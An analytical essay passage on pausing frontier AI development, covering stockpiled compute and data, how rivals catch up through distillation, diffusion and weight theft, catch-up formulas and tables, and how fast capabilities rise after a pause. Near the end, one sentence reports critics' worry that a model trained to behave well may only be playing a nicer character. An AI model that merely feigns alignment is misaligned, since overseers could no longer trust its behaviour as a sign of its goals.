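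Redirecting everyone to safety research would not entirely prevent this buildup. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work, and thinks a regulator would find it very hard to separate the two. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful as a researcher.

### Data prepared in advance

Patel and Han measured a 12-fold gain from better data, more than three times the gain from better models. Millidge (2025) had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Patel and Han mostly compared ways of filtering web text, which is in finite supply. Developers now also spend billions of dollars on data made specifically for training, and most of that work could continue while training was paused.

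Synthetic data is text that an AI model has written, such as explanations or worked solutions. A developer can generate it with any chips that are not serving customers, discard the poor examples and store the rest. The main limit on its usefulness is the ability of the model that writes it. Data from an existing model (the teacher) can bring a smaller model up to the teacher's level with little compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability using 3% of the teacher's training compute. To train a model stronger than the teacher, the developer needs a way to select answers that are better than the teacher's usual ones.

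Automatic grading makes that selection possible in some fields. A programming task can come with tests that the code must pass, and a mathematics problem can have an answer that a computer checks. Developers call such a task, together with the software in which the model attempts it, a training environment. Building one takes skilled work, but a developer can then use it to train any number of models. A lab that spent a year building environments could begin reinforcement learning on all of them the day its pause ended.

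Some of these environments would be badly matched to the new model. Reinforcement learning works by rewarding success, so the model has to succeed sometimes. Millidge attributes reinforcement learning's recent progress partly to base models having become good enough to earn some reward from the start. A developer can easily check whether a task suits a model it already has, but during a pause it has to guess which tasks will be neither too hard nor too easy for the next one.

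Customers also provide data. Developers can use their conversations, and the logs of agents working for them, to learn what people want from AI and where it fails. A paused developer that moves its spare chips to serving customers collects more of this data. The AI Futures Project warns that companies could train on these logs later, or pay an outside company to run models on practice tasks and send back the graded results. It proposes forbidding both. Without such rules, companies could prepare the next model on chips that appeared to be doing ordinary commercial work.

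A pause might be especially useful for collecting data that takes a long time to gather. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow a rapid takeoff but not prevent it. If so, companies that kept recording how people work during a long pause could reduce how much these shortages slowed a later takeoff. The effect would be small after six months and could be considerable after several years.

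### What a paused developer loses

Developers learn to run very large training jobs mainly by running them. As models and chip counts grow, calculations become unstable, memory runs out, and communication between chips slows training. Patel and Han suspect that recent model research was valuable mainly because it solved such problems and so made larger runs possible, not because it saved compute. If they are right, a lab that runs only small experiments misses much of the most important work.

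Even leading labs find large pretraining runs difficult. SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI had problems with pretraining, which it had fixed by the end of the 18 months it spent building on GPT-4o. This suggests that a lab can't assume its next big run will work because the last one did. It isn't evidence that skills decay in a pause, since OpenAI wasn't pausing and kept training its models in other ways.

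In the example of a one-year pause, the first run afterwards would be four times as large as any the team had attempted. A cautious developer would try a smaller run first, which would take extra time but let it learn from the failures. During the pause, it could also keep up its skills by repeating runs at the old size, if the terms allowed this, perhaps to train safer versions of its existing model. Those runs wouldn't show what breaks at four times the scale.

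During a pause, staff have time to study their current models, so they probably understand how those models behave better at the end than at the beginning. But the more the next model differs from the current ones, the less this knowledge helps them predict how it will behave. Training settings that suited the old model may be wrong for a much larger one trained on a year's worth of new data with a dozen untested methods. Tests designed to catch the old model's failures may also miss new ones.

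These losses are hard to quantify but are probably modest after six months. Because of them, a developer that pauses will tend to get less out of its stock than multiplying its compute by its efficiency would imply. A rival that keeps training large models avoids these losses.

### Who holds each stock

The leader keeps some of its methods to itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Evidently the company believes it knows things that would help its competitors.

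Secret methods protect a paused leader because followers have to rediscover them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a model of how smaller developers catch up, assumes for simplicity that better hardware, methods and data help everyone. It acknowledges that followers could catch up much more slowly if leaders kept their innovations private, though they would still catch up somewhat in the long run if the field made any shared progress. Customer logs are even harder to replicate than methods, because a rival would need similar customers. Training environments protect the leader less when it buys them from suppliers, who may be able to sell similar ones to others.

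Published methods are available to everyone, but if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most important improvements help more at larger scale, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute benefits less from the same idea. Publication during a pause still favours the follower in one respect, because the follower can use the method in a large training run immediately while the leader has to wait. This is a drawback of the AI Futures Project's proposal that companies publish most of the code and results from their safety research, to discourage them from using that research as a cover for capabilities work.

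Stolen methods also add to the overhang. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would leave China with worse algorithms and models to steal. This is true if the pause stops research. But if the leader stopped only its large training runs while thousands of AI agents kept looking for better methods, there would be more to steal each month, and limiting what China could take would depend on how well the leader kept its secrets.

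## How rivals catch up with a leader that has stopped

How long a leader can pause before a follower catches up depends on the size of the lead and on how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion rather than its own research.

### How far ahead the leader is

Most published estimates of the lead compare the United States with China. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months. Dan Wang puts it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026). Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's top models were behind by "several months or more". Dario Amodei wrote in November that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). His figure is closer to a ceiling than to a typical lead, so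 it is compatible with the lower estimates.

Release dates can suggest a much smaller lead. The Chinese model Kimi K3 came out 7 days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* looks more closely at what the tests measure and rejects the conclusion that Kimi K3 had caught up with them, though its test scores suggest this when taken at face value. Release dates also leave out models that a leader has finished but not released.

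The same essay says that the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a lead of four to eight months means the leader's models could complete tasks two to four times as long as the follower's models can.

A company that pauses alone has closer followers than China. Amodei describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart.

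### What reaches the follower

A rival can learn from a leader by training on its models' answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports more than 16 million interactions with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which Anthropic describes as systematic distillation by Chinese labs. Seth's *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed such copying for how quickly Chinese rivals were closing the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping the copying, and the number of interactions doesn't show how much the copiers' models improved.

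Knowledge also spreads without anyone copying a model. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, it spreads through gossip between researchers, staff who move to labs with less compute, and labs that reconstruct an innovation from public information. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. Several labs built reasoning models after OpenAI released o1. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because labs try harder once they know something can be done. A leader that has stopped gives its followers no new demonstrations of what is possible.

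Rivals could catch up much faster through theft. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by copying models or stealing their weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and someone who steals them can run the model without knowing how to train it. Parrack adds that American labs would probably need help to protect themselves against a state.

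Nobody has measured how much these channels contribute together. The essay *America First* proposes measuring this as the share of each non-American release that derives from the public capabilities of American models. Chinese labs also invent their own methods, so the share is presumably well below 100%.

### A formula for catch-up time

Gan derives a formula for how long a follower needs to catch up. Let G be the capability gap when the leader stops, a the capability the follower gains each month from its own research, and d the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. If d is 0.1, diffusion gives the follower 5 points in a month when the gap is 50 points, but only 2 once the gap has fallen to 20.

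The gap therefore shrinks by a plus d times whatever gap is left. If both a and d stay constant, the gap t months after the stop is

gap(t) = (G + a/d) × e^(−dt) − a/d.

The follower catches up when this reaches zero. Solving for that moment gives the catch-up time, T:

T = ln(1 + u) / d, where u = dG/a.

The quantity u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. Diffusion's share of the total is u/(1 + u), which is 50% when u is 1 and 80% when u is 4.

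Since nobody has measured a or d, Gan works backwards from the lead. Suppose the follower was keeping pace before the stop, so that the lead was neither growing nor shrinking. The follower was then gaining a + dG a month, and at that speed it would have reached the leader's current level in G/(a + dG) months, which is the lead. Dividing the catch-up time by the lead leaves an expression that contains only u:

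T / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The middle of the group's range for the US lead is six months, so the catch-up time T is twice the lead. The equation then gives u ≈ 3.9, since 4.9 × ln(4.9) / 3.9 is almost exactly 2. At that value, diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress at the start, and d is about 13% a month.

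Gan describes both the lead and the one-year catch-up time as judgments that the model uses as illustrative inputs. The 80% follows from those judgments if the formula is right, so it is not independent evidence that China depends on American AI. With the same one-year catch-up time, a four-month lead would imply that diffusion supplies 94% of China's progress, and an eight-month lead would imply 58%. If the lead is six months but China could catch up in eight, the share is only about 45%.

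### Fast at first, slow at the end

With a six-month lead and a one-year catch-up time, and a starting gap of 100 points, the formula gives the following path.

| Months after the leader stops | Gap left | Follower's gain per month | Share of gain from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16.7 | 80% |
| 3 | 59 | 11.2 | 70% |
| 6 | 31 | 7.5 | 55% |
| 9 | 12 | 5.0 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0% |

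Here the follower slows as it catches up with the stopped leader, closing 41 points of the gap in the first three months and only 12 in the last three. When it draws level, it is moving at a fifth of its original speed because it has nothing left to copy. Catching up therefore takes twice as long as the leader's six-month lead suggests.

A leader that watches only the gap could be alarmed too early. The gap halves in less than four months, but the follower then needs about eight more months to catch up.

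The lead is an even worse guide during a pause. It is the number of months since the leader reached the follower's current level, and that includes the months of the pause. In this example, the lead grows from six months at the start of the pause to almost eight halfway through and almost twelve just before the follower catches up. It then drops to zero. A government that relied on this figure would believe its position was improving until it lost first place.

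The real slowdown would probably be milder, because the simple formula holds the follower's own research constant while its stock of chips would be growing. Gan's full model includes this growth, assuming that compute doubles every six months and that research speeds up with the square root of compute, so the same researchers' output doubles every year. When the model is fitted to the same lead and catch-up time, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. With those values, the follower is still progressing at about two fifths of its original speed when it catches up.

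A leader that is overtaken might regain its lead. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader stops for three years. The follower passes it after one year but then has to rely on its own research, which is slow. The leader resumes with three years' worth of additional compute and still finishes takeoff first, 39.6 months after it stopped. However, even a temporary lead might be enough for the follower to do lasting harm.

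### When the follower needs little help

The follower needs the extra time because it depends on the leader. Gan also calculates catch-up times for followers that are equally far behind but do more of the research themselves. In the table, research speed is the follower's speed as a fraction of what the leader's would be at the same level of capability. The third column gives the share of the leader's compute that would produce that speed under the square-root rule.

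| Initial progress from diffusion | Follower's research speed | Equivalent share of leader's compute | Catch-up time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 1.7% | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 7% | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 18% | 7.6 |
| None | 0.71 | 50% | 6.0 |
| None | 1.00 | 100% | 4.4 |

A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months without copying anything. It takes less than six months because the follower now has more compute than the leader had when it made the same progress. The follower also speeds up as it approaches the leader's level.

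The first row is hard to reconcile with other researchers' estimates for China. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, but that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this advantage makes the American lab's research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The Chinese lab's research speed is then about 0.53 of the American lab's, compared with the 0.13 that Gan's main example requires. A speed of 0.53 falls between the third and fourth rows of the table, where catch-up takes between 6 and 7.6 months.

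In Gan's model, a follower can't have a research speed of 0.53, a steady lag of six months and a catch-up time of a year, so at least one of these estimates has to change. The one-year estimate could still be right if Chinese labs use their compute less effectively than the square-root rule predicts, or are more than six months behind. If Parrack's estimate is about right, the United States would have perhaps seven months instead of twelve. The Chinese government could shorten this further by pooling its companies' compute in a single project while American companies kept working separately, which Parrack considers as an objection.

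The last row of the table is more relevant to a company pausing alone, because its closest rivals are other American labs with large stocks of chips and only a few months to make up. For a rival with equal compute that is three months behind, Gan's formula for followers without diffusion gives a catch-up time of about two and a half months. A year-long pause that might leave the United States level with China would leave the company well behind its domestic competitors, unless a rule made them pause too.

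The formula also assumes that diffusion is gradual and depends only on the capability gap. This describes distillation reasonably well, since distillation helps less as the copy approaches the original. It doesn't describe theft, because a single theft of a model's weights could close the gap overnight. It also leaves out the theft of methods the leader has found but not yet used, which could take a follower past a leader that was still paused.

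### Slowing down without being overtaken

A leader can also slow down without stopping. In the constant-speed version of Gan's model, a follower never overtakes a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. It does overtake a slower leader if both continue for long enough.

A follower well behind the leader can move faster than the leader because diffusion helps it. That help shrinks as the gap closes and disappears when the two are level, so the follower can pass only if its own research is faster than the leader's. If v is the leader's new speed, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and d is the speed that diffusion adds per unit of gap, the gap settles at (v − a)/d. A negative value means the follower overtakes the leader.

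In the worked example, the follower gains 3.4 points a month from its own research, while the leader was gaining 16.7 before it slowed. The threshold is therefore about a fifth of the leader's original speed. With the same one-year catch-up time, the threshold would be 6% for a four-month lead and about 42% for an eight-month lead. A longer lead raises the threshold here because it implies the follower was doing more of its own research.

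A leader that slows down but stays above the threshold remains in front, though by a smaller margin. If it slows to half its original speed, its lead shrinks from 100 points towards 37, and the time it could stop completely before rivals caught up falls from 12 months to just under seven. At a quarter of its original speed, it would still never be overtaken, but if it then stopped, rivals would catch up in only about a month and a half. A leader that expects to need a full stop later should therefore slow down by less than the threshold allows.

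In Gan's full model, a leader that normally devotes half of its compute to capability research can cut this share to 0.86% and stay ahead. If it cuts the share to 0.5% and devotes a quarter of its compute to safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The threshold is so low because the follower's research runs at only 0.13 times the leader's usual speed. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the leader can match the follower with 0.13², or about 1.7%, of its usual research compute.

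Parrack's estimate implies a much higher threshold. To match a follower whose research speed is 0.53, the leader would have to devote about 14% of its compute to capability research. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use 70% of their compute for serving customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for capability research. The group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% would, for a total of 10%. That is far above Gan's threshold but below 14%, so a follower as strong as Parrack's estimate implies would eventually overtake the leader. The group answers that the United States could speed up again if China was about to become dominant, but this would work only if the government noticed in time and the companies could accelerate quickly.

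### What gives the leader more time

Governments and companies can extend catch-up time by slowing the follower's research, for instance with chip restrictions, or by improving security to reduce diffusion. Gan's full model gives the following results, starting from 12 months.

| Change | Catch-up time in months |
|---|---|
| Growth of the follower's research capacity halved | 13.3 |
| Follower's research speed cut by a quarter | 13.5 |
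| Diffusion halved | 14.9 |

Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity has a small effect because the follower keeps all the chips it already has. Its capacity would still rise by about 40% in a year, instead of doubling, so a restriction announced when the pause begins has little time to work. Halving diffusion has an immediate effect, at a time when diffusion supplies most of the follower's progress. Stopping diffusion completely would extend catch-up time to about 20 months, according to Gan's formula.

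Chip restrictions and security complement each other because they slow a follower at different times. Security slows it in the early months, when it is mostly copying the leader, and a shortage of chips slows it as it nears the leader's level, when it has to do its own research.

The relative value of cutting the follower's research and cutting diffusion depends on the lead. In the constant-speed formula, with a six-month lead and a one-year catch-up time, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. With a four-month lead, the cut in diffusion adds about 0.8 months and the cut in research about 0.4. With an eight-month lead, the cut in diffusion adds about 0.4 months and the cut in research about 0.8. A two-month error in estimating the lead, which is well within the range of current estimates, can therefore change which policy looks better.

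Restrictions imposed years before a pause could have a larger effect, because the follower would also start further behind. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's policy paper *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* cites an analysis in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei reaches only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs still stay close to the frontier by smuggling chips, using data centres abroad and copying American models. The paper suggests that closing these routes could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. That is two to four times the six-month lead in Gan's example, though the estimate comes from a company that is lobbying for the restrictions.

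Amodei wants to combine such restrictions with a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says the United States should seek to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei replies to people who worry about China that the United States has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills as ways to restrain China.

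### Less to copy

The AI Futures Project argues that a pause may itself slow the follower, since it leaves less to distil or steal. In Gan's example, the follower reaches the leader's current level in six months if the leader keeps going, and in twelve if it stops. The pause delays the follower by six months but still allows it to catch up, so those who say that pausing slows China and those who say it gives away the lead can both be right.

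*America First* suggests that if Chinese releases depend heavily on what American companies make public, coordination among American labs might slow the frontier almost as effectively as a global agreement, and much sooner. American companies might even preserve their lead by releasing new capabilities more slowly while continuing to make progress internally. The essay describes this as speculation.

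The argument, like the one-year catch-up time, depends on how much of China's progress comes from the United States, which nobody has measured. If the share is 80%, an American pause slows China a great deal and the United States has plenty of time before China catches up. If China could keep pace through its own research, the pause would not slow it at all, and the United States would have six months or less. The two advantages of pausing are therefore likely to occur together or not at all, so a government can't count on one to make up for the lack of the other.

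Security could make the effect larger. The AI Futures Project warns that if American companies race to superhuman AI with their current security, China could obtain it almost immediately afterwards. Slowing down while rapidly improving security might therefore leave the United States with a larger lead at the level where a lead matters most. Parrack also sees time to secure the labs as one of the main benefits of a slower pace. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, and gave better protection of its model weights as a main reason. In the worked example, six weeks of complete standstill would shrink a leader's capability gap by a little over a fifth. Permanently halving diffusion would add about twice as many months to the time rivals need to catch up as the delay had used up, but it is unclear how much security can improve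 in six weeks.

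## How fast capabilities rise once the pause ends

Suppose a leading developer pauses for a year at the start of a takeoff that would otherwise have lasted 18 months. If it resumes at its old rate, takeoff still needs 18 months and ends a year late. If its capabilities jump to where they would have been without the pause, takeoff needs only six more months and ends on the original date. AI Impacts expects the actual outcome to fall somewhere between these two.

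### Between the old rate and a full jump

If chips keep arriving and researchers keep working during the pause, progress will probably resume faster than its old rate. It would resume at the old rate if nothing useful accumulated in the meantime.

A full jump is also unlikely, because compute alone does not bring a developer to where it would have been without the pause. AI Impacts asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of that size in 2018. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer using methods four years older would have needed about 80 times as much compute to match GPT-4. A paused leader is in a better position than that developer because it can look for new methods during the pause, but it can't test them in larger runs.

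A developer that resumes training after a pause lacks the models it would have trained in the meantime. Training a smaller model the year before would have given its engineers practice, and that model could have helped develop the next one. That help matters most during takeoff, when AI does much of the research.

### A takeoff after a pause, step by step

Gan works out an intermediate case in which only chips accumulate. In the model, the pace of progress equals research capacity multiplied by how much the current AI helps with research. That help rises tenfold over the takeoff. Research capacity is the square root of the compute used for capability research. As in Gan's model of catch-up, compute quadruples each year, so research capacity doubles each year.

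If one unit is the research that capacity allows in the first year at full speed, the second year allows two units and the third allows four, so the total after t years is 2^t − 1 units. Takeoff at full speed lasts a year and a half, so it requires 2^1.5 − 1, or about 1.83 units. Help from better models doesn't change this requirement, because that help depends on the capability reached, not on the date.

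Now let the leader stop at the start for D months while its compute keeps growing. Its research capacity when it resumes is 2^(D/12) times what it was. Over the next R months it can do 2^(D/12) × (2^(R/12) − 1) units of research. Takeoff ends when this reaches 1.83, which gives the remaining time in months:

R = 12 × log₂(1 + (2^1.5 − 1) × 2^(−D/12)).

After a one-year pause, for example, the leader could do two units of research in the first year. It needs only 1.83 units, so it finishes in 11.2 months.

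| Length of pause (months) | Months left after resuming | Delay to the end of takeoff (months) | Speed on resuming | Months spent in the upper half of the capability scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0 | 0 | 1× | 2.9 |
| 6 | 14.4 | 2.4 | 1.4× | 2.5 |
| 12 | 11.2 | 5.2 | 2× | 2.1 |
| 24 | 6.5 | 12.5 | 4× | 1.4 |
| 36 | 3.6 | 21.6 | 8× | 0.8 |

The speeds compare the leader with itself at the same capability without a pause. Anything above 1× is catch-up growth.

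A one-year pause therefore delays the end of takeoff by only about five months. The leader makes up the other seven months gradually, so it still reaches the first level above its paused model a full year late. A rival could overtake it at that point, so Gan counts the whole year against the leader's lead.

Catch-up growth is fastest at the beginning. After a one-year pause, the leader starts at twice its normal speed for that level of capability, but is only 35% faster by the end. It slows because it has more compute at each level than it would have had without the pause, and this advantage shrinks as it makes up time. After a three-year pause, its speed is eight times normal at first and about three and a half times normal at the end.

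A pause later in takeoff leaves less time to catch up. If the leader stops for a year when it is 12 months into takeoff, it again resumes at twice the speed. But the remaining progress would have taken only six months without the pause, and now takes 3.3. Takeoff therefore ends about nine months late, compared with five for the earlier pause.

### How much the assumptions matter

The square root is a guess about how much extra compute speeds up research. If research sped up in proportion to compute, and takeoff at full speed still lasted 18 months, a one-year pause would leave 8.8 months. If quadrupling compute made research only 1.4 times as fast, the pause would leave 13.6 months.

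The square root may be too low for takeoff. In Tadepalli's formula, research speed depends on both labour and compute for experiments, with exponents that sum to one. Once AI supplies the labour, extra chips can increase both, and research speed would then rise in proportion to compute. But large numbers of AI researchers may duplicate one another's work.

Compute growth during the pause matters about as much. If the leader's spending stays flat, its compute slightly more than doubles in a year instead of quadrupling. It would then need about 14 months to finish, assuming its compute returned to the usual growth rate after the pause.

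Forecasts of how long takeoff will last vary widely. Gan cites median forecasts of 9 to 18 months from the AI Futures Project's model, which also gives some probability to takeoffs lasting well over three years. If takeoff would last nine months at full speed without a pause, then after a one-year pause it lasts 5.1 months and ends about eight months later than it otherwise would. If it would last three years, it lasts 26 months after the same pause and ends only two months later. The delay is smaller because a longer takeoff gives the leader more time to use its extra chips.

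In Gan's model, all capability research stops during the pause, so no new methods accumulate. In many real pauses, some of this research would continue. The next table extends Gan's equations to a leader that stores new methods for a year and applies them all as soon as the pause ends.

| What accumulates during a one-year pause | Months left after resuming |
|---|---|
| Nothing (progress resumes at its old rate) | 18.0 |
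| Chips | 11.2 |
| Chips, and methods found at a quarter of the usual speed | 10.1 |
| Chips, and methods found at full speed with the paused model's help | 7.2 |
| Everything the leader would have had without a pause (a full jump) | 6.0 |

Tadepalli's formula implies that if a developer cuts its research compute to a twentieth, its research continues at roughly a quarter of the usual speed. That much research shortens the remaining takeoff by only a month, so a pause that nearly stops research is almost as effective as one that stops it completely. A pause that stops only large training runs is much weaker, because the leader could continue most of its research.

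The last two rows differ by a little over a month, which is the time the missing intermediate models would have saved by helping with research. That difference doesn't include the engineering experience or test results that the leader would have gained by training them. Stored methods may also fail when the leader combines them in a larger run, so 7.2 months is an optimistic estimate of how fast the leader could go.

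### How an overtaken leader can finish first

Most of the chips that accumulate during the pause belong to the leader, so the leader gains most when everyone can use their chips again. People who warn that a pause lets a rival win tend to overlook this.

In the three-year pause that Gan simulates, the follower passes the leader after 12 months and then has nobody to copy. Over the remaining two years, the follower covers only about a fifth of the capability scale.

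The leader now has eight times its original research capacity. It catches up with the follower in less than two months and completes takeoff at month 39.6 (the 36 months of the pause plus the 3.6 months in the table). The follower would have finished around month 48 by the same equations.

The follower in this example does research only 0.13 times as fast as the leader. At 0.27 times the leader's speed, it would finish around month 37, narrowly ahead of the leader. At 0.53 times, the speed that Parrack's estimates imply for a leading Chinese lab, it would finish around month 28, before the leader resumed. Against that faster follower, the leader could pause for about 19 months and still finish first.

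A company that pauses alone can't count on this effect. If its closest rival has as much compute, whichever is ahead when the pause ends will stay ahead, because both then do research at the same speed. The leader in the simulation also keeps buying chips at the usual rate for three years, which would be hard for a company selling an ageing model.

The simulation makes one pessimistic assumption about the leader, which is that it learns nothing from the follower after the follower passes it. In practice, the leader could copy the follower's published methods and model outputs.

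### Why a stock takes time to use

Gan's equation treats progress as continuous, but a large training run can currently take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). At three months each, six consecutive runs fit in an 18-month takeoff, three fit in the 11.2 months left after a one-year pause, and one fits in the 3.6 months left after a three-year pause. After a five-year pause, the equation gives less than a month for the whole takeoff, which is too short for even one run. The equation therefore probably overstates how quickly capability would rise after a very long pause.

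Extra chips can shorten a training run only if the developer doesn't use them to make the run larger. With four times as many chips working together equally well, a leader could repeat its last three-month run in about three weeks, but a run four times as large would still take three months.

Chan and colleagues describe two other ways a developer could avoid the delay. It could keep improving the same model after its main training, or find more efficient training methods so that a shorter run reaches the same capability. They are unsure how much either approach can help.

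Before a large training run, researchers have to work out what to train. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If a leader divides its compute the same way after a pause, it will use most of its extra chips for experiments first.

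A large stock of chips lets researchers run many experiments at once, but it helps much less when they need the result of one experiment to design the next. If a new method needs ten successive rounds of testing and each round takes two weeks, the work takes 20 weeks, however many other experiments run at the same time. The developer can save time by guessing several possible results and testing the next step for each, but most of that compute is wasted.

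The size of the increase in compute matters too. AI Impacts considers two extreme possibilities for a developer that can suddenly do a much larger training run. The extra compute might turn efficiently into capability, or compute far beyond the largest previous run might add almost no capability because nobody yet knows how to use it. The real effect is again somewhere in between, and a modest increase is presumably easier to use than a huge one.

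In Gan's model, a one-year pause leaves a leader with four times its original compute, and it might be able to use all of it in a single step. A three-year pause leaves it with 64 times its original compute. Reaching that scale in three fourfold steps, with one three-month run at each, would take nine months instead of the 3.6 months in the table, which is still half the length of the original takeoff. These delays make a sudden jump unlikely, but progress could still be considerably faster than it would have been without the pause.

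### When AI does the research

AI that automates AI research could remove some of these delays. In what researchers call a "software intelligence explosion", AI improves the methods for building AI, the better AI improves them further, and progress accelerates without new hardware. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at a running cost similar to today's, one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

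More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because discoveries get harder as people use up the easy ones. Chan and colleagues use a number, r, for the returns to research effort. If r is above 1 once AI does all the research, each software improvement adds enough research labour to outweigh the growing difficulty, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows. They cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held progress back, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation.

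That calculation leaves out a shortage of chips for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea of such an explosion. A million AI researchers with good ideas would achieve little if they spent most of their time waiting for chips to test those ideas.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily research labour can replace research compute. Their baseline model suggests that labour can replace compute quite easily, in which case a shortage of chips need not prevent an intelligence explosion. Their second model assumes that the necessary experiments get larger as frontier models do. It suggests that labour can hardly replace compute at all, and that more AI researchers would not produce explosive progress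 without a proportional increase in chips. Their data on compute and wages were too limited to settle which model is right.

The size of the compute overhang matters more if labour can't easily replace compute, because automated research then needs chips most, and a pause leaves the leader with a lot of them. If labour can easily replace compute, the leader could accelerate after a pause even without a large stock of chips. In Gan's model, the leader has four times as much compute after a year, but its best model is no larger, so it can run four times as many experiments at that model's size. This advantage shrinks as its models grow. Once its frontier runs are four times as large, each experiment at that scale takes four times as much compute, and the leader needs still more chips to keep up the pace.

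If scarce compute makes an intelligence explosion from software alone unlikely, it is also a good reason to worry about a compute overhang. The same scarcity would slow research during the pause and make the stored chips more useful afterwards.

Whether progress keeps accelerating after the leader has used up its stock depends on how much AI improves AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that acceleration could sustain itself without more chips or people if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index made research and development at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the gain per point has been roughly 9%, though it has recently been rising. This is compatible with the estimates of r above 1 because those describe research after full automation. At 9%, a leader that had used up its stock would need to keep adding chips or staff to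 keep accelerating.

AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose a training run has two stages that cost the same, and AI cuts the cost of one by 90%. The total cost falls by only 45%, and it can't fall by more than half until the other stage improves too. The paper predicts that this will produce "growth spurts", in which progress surges and then stalls. AI is likely to help most with improvements it can test cheaply, such as making existing models run faster, and least with those that require expensive training to test, such as a new type of model.

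A leader whose AI agents kept working during the pause may have already developed many of the cheap improvements. It could apply them quickly when the pause ended, but further progress would depend more on the expensive tests it had postponed. The agents could choose better tests and prepare them well, but they would still have to wait for the results.

Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much long training runs would limit automated research. They propose that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how much their progress is limited by compute, data, training time and tasks that are hard to automate. A government would need much the same information to predict how fast capabilities would rise after a pause.

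## Whether a faster rise afterwards cancels the safety gained

In Gan's example, a leader that pauses for a year at the start of takeoff finishes the rest in about 11 months instead of 18. It gets an extra year to make its models safe, but then goes through the most dangerous stretch of AI development faster. Critics of pausing think the faster pace could reduce safety by more than the extra year adds. Whether it does depends on how much the leader learns while it waits and on how danger changes with speed.

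### The case that a pause backfires

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in a 2023 essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, that safety researchers need powerful models to study, because they learn which methods work by trying them on such models. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, safety researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. Belrose thought much of this work had turned out to be useless or misleading, and that methods tried on real language models, such as training them on human ratings of their answers, had done much better. She expected a pause to bring back the earlier conditions. After it ended, capability would probably rise fast, and researchers would have little time with each new model.

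The historical comparison is weaker than it looks because researchers before 2020 had no strong models, whereas researchers in a pause would keep all existing models. The models of 2026 can do a large share of AI research themselves, and Amodei argues that they make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Critics also doubted that the newer methods had achieved as much as Belrose supposed, since a model trained to behave well may only have learned to play a nicer character.

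They also objected to the assumption that the pause would end suddenly. They wanted a stopgap until governments could agree on lasting rules, and did not propose removing every limit afterwards. Belrose replied that the lasting rules would probably never come. This is a good reply when one company or country pauses alone, since it will have to resume at some point even without an agreement.

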